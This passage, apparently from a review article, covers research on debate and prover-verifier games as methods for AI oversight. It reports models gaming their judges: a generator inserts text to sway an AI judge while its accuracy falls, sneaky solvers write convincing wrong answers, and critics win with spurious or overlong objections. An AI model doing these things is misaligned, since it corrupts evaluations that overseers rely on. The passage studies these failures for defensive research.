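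Arnesen and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of consultancy. These figures average over different stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Consultants who appear side by side never see each other's arguments, so replying to the opponent explains at most about 2 points of the 9-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. Most of the benefit came from the judge hearing both sides.

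Training also changed how the models argued. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which was not used in their training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the training judge's quirks.

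In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that a weaker reader could check. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly. The model became accurate, but people given 45 seconds per solution found its work harder to judge than before, and late in training much of that work was unintelligible.

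They then trained the solver against a much smaller model, the *verifier*. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The solver then played one of two roles. In the helpful role, it got the most reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that did. The next round's verifier trained on solutions from both roles.

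People judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained solver's and were correct much more often. They were still correct less often than solutions from the solver trained only for correctness. People got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but that finding comes from a pilot study with ten people who saw solutions from the early rounds first, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

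The method needs an answer key, both to train the verifier and to reward the solver. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver based only on the verifier's score, though they still used the key to retrain the verifier. In the same flawed pilot, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions this version produced.

### Training a generator and a critic together

The largest test of debate as a training method appeared in August 2026. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during the training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems.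 The model being trained started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

One model played both sides of the debate. As the generator, Alice, it wrote a solution. As the critic, Bob, it read the solution and wrote a critique. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for Alice, the rewards are

Alice: r  Bob: 1 − r

so if six of the eight votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Bob gains from every vote against Alice, whether or not her answer is right. In the baseline there was no Bob, and Alice earned r for convincing the judge alone.

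The researchers knew all the answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison where they trained the model with the answer key as its reward. That comparison shows roughly how much the model could learn from these problems.

### Telling better answers from a worse judge

A rise in r can mean that Alice's solutions have improved or that the judge has become easier to fool. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the judge's verdicts tracked the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

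(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

Suppose 70 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward is 0.66, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness is 0.64. Later in training, 70 solutions are still right, but the judge accepts 69 of them and 27 of the wrong ones. The reward rises to 0.96 and the correlation drops to 0.20, though Alice is no better at mathematics. The judge's accuracy falls much less, from 84% to 72%. The correlation also falls if Bob talks the judge into rejecting right answers.

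Kenton and colleagues treat a falling correlation as reward hacking. It could also fall without reward hacking, if Alice makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. That can't fully explain the baseline, where Alice's accuracy eventually fell while her reward kept rising.

### A higher peak that lasted

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
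| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 45%

The percentage is uncertain. The figure for the answer key comes from a single training run, and if the true value were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 75.9%, the percentage would rise to about 66%. The gain is only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

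After peaking at 72.6%, the baseline's accuracy declined with further training, while debate's stayed near its best level. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when the baseline has peaked, and the reward keeps rising, so they have no reason to stop. With debate, they could stop too late and lose little accuracy. Comparing the two peaks therefore understates debate's advantage on the tasks it is meant for, where there is no answer key.

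In the baseline, Alice learned to influence the judge instead of solving the problem. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained one kind of text meant to sway the verdict. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Such tricks seem to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The gap between rewards on training problems and on held-out ones was much smaller when the rewards came from the AI judge than when they came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific.

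Debate largely prevented these habits in Alice, but training took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions.

Two simpler remedies failed. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. When the judge instead compared two solutions and picked the better one, as raters do in RLHF, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline.

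### When a reply helps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Alice then fooled it much sooner in the baseline. Adding Bob's critique helped, and letting Alice answer it helped further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone.

With the normal judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from the reply. Elasky and colleagues similarly found, without any training, that judges who benefited from debate got nearly all of that benefit from the critic's first message. A reply may be worth including only when the judge, such as a novice, can check little on its own. But the replies became accusatory and emphatic, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better arguments.

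### When the critic fools the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem. The judge gave too much weight to length, as people sometimes do. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward when Bob went over. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The favorable results thus depend on a rule the researchers added after debate failed without it. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, the judge will probably be fooled in a debate without such limits.

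The limit also restricts honest criticism. Bob can point out a wrong sum in 50 words, but he may need several hundred to explain why a plausible method doesn't apply to a problem. If he can't fit that explanation within the limit, the judge may accept the solution, and Alice then earns a reward for the mistake.

Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and made what Brown-Cohen and Kenton call "silly, surface level attempts" to win over the judge, though he also often pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to argue against Alice as strongly as he could. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did under either version, because he got no reward for conceding.

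Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if Bob argues one-sidedly or even lies. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the critiques, so Bob's job is to attack that answer as hard as he can. This is reasonable as long as his false objections don't teach Alice the wrong lessons. But Alice and Bob are the same model, and half of its training rewarded it for attacking solutions whether or not they were right. Kenton and colleagues didn't test whether this made it less honest on other tasks.

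### A similar experiment with a different emphasis

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the generator's accuracy still rose.

These two results are compatible because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still receives twice as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training favors right solutions. The danger is that the critic becomes equally persuasive against right and wrong solutions, which would leave the generator nothing to learn from.

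Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and the model. Wells's team used MATH, an easier set of problems, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of them and recognize correct solutions. It had little left to learn about solving or criticizing. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weak. Their own model was more capable, worked on harder problems and had room to improve in both roles. They also trained all of its parameters.

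This is plausible, but nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. The word limit could also explain part of the difference, since Kenton's critic overwhelmed the judge without one. In both experiments the critic could win by making the judge reject correct work, so the results differ less on the danger than on how easily developers can contain it.

### Can a critic learn to argue for the truth?

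Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob on his own, using the answer key. He learned to classify Alice's answers as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from.

Part of the difficulty may be that the judge ruled only on Alice's final answer, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right number. Once Bob has exposed such a step, the judge can't rely on the rest of the solution and may have to solve the problem itself, which is work that debate should, in theory, spare a weak judge.

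Competition mathematics has known answers, so researchers can check whether a judge has been fooled. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to try debate next on fuzzy tasks, such as judging writing or open-ended research, and suggest that a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training could replace the answer key. Liu and colleagues used a judge of that kind, but some of their models fooled it, and the researchers discovered this only by reading the models' answers.
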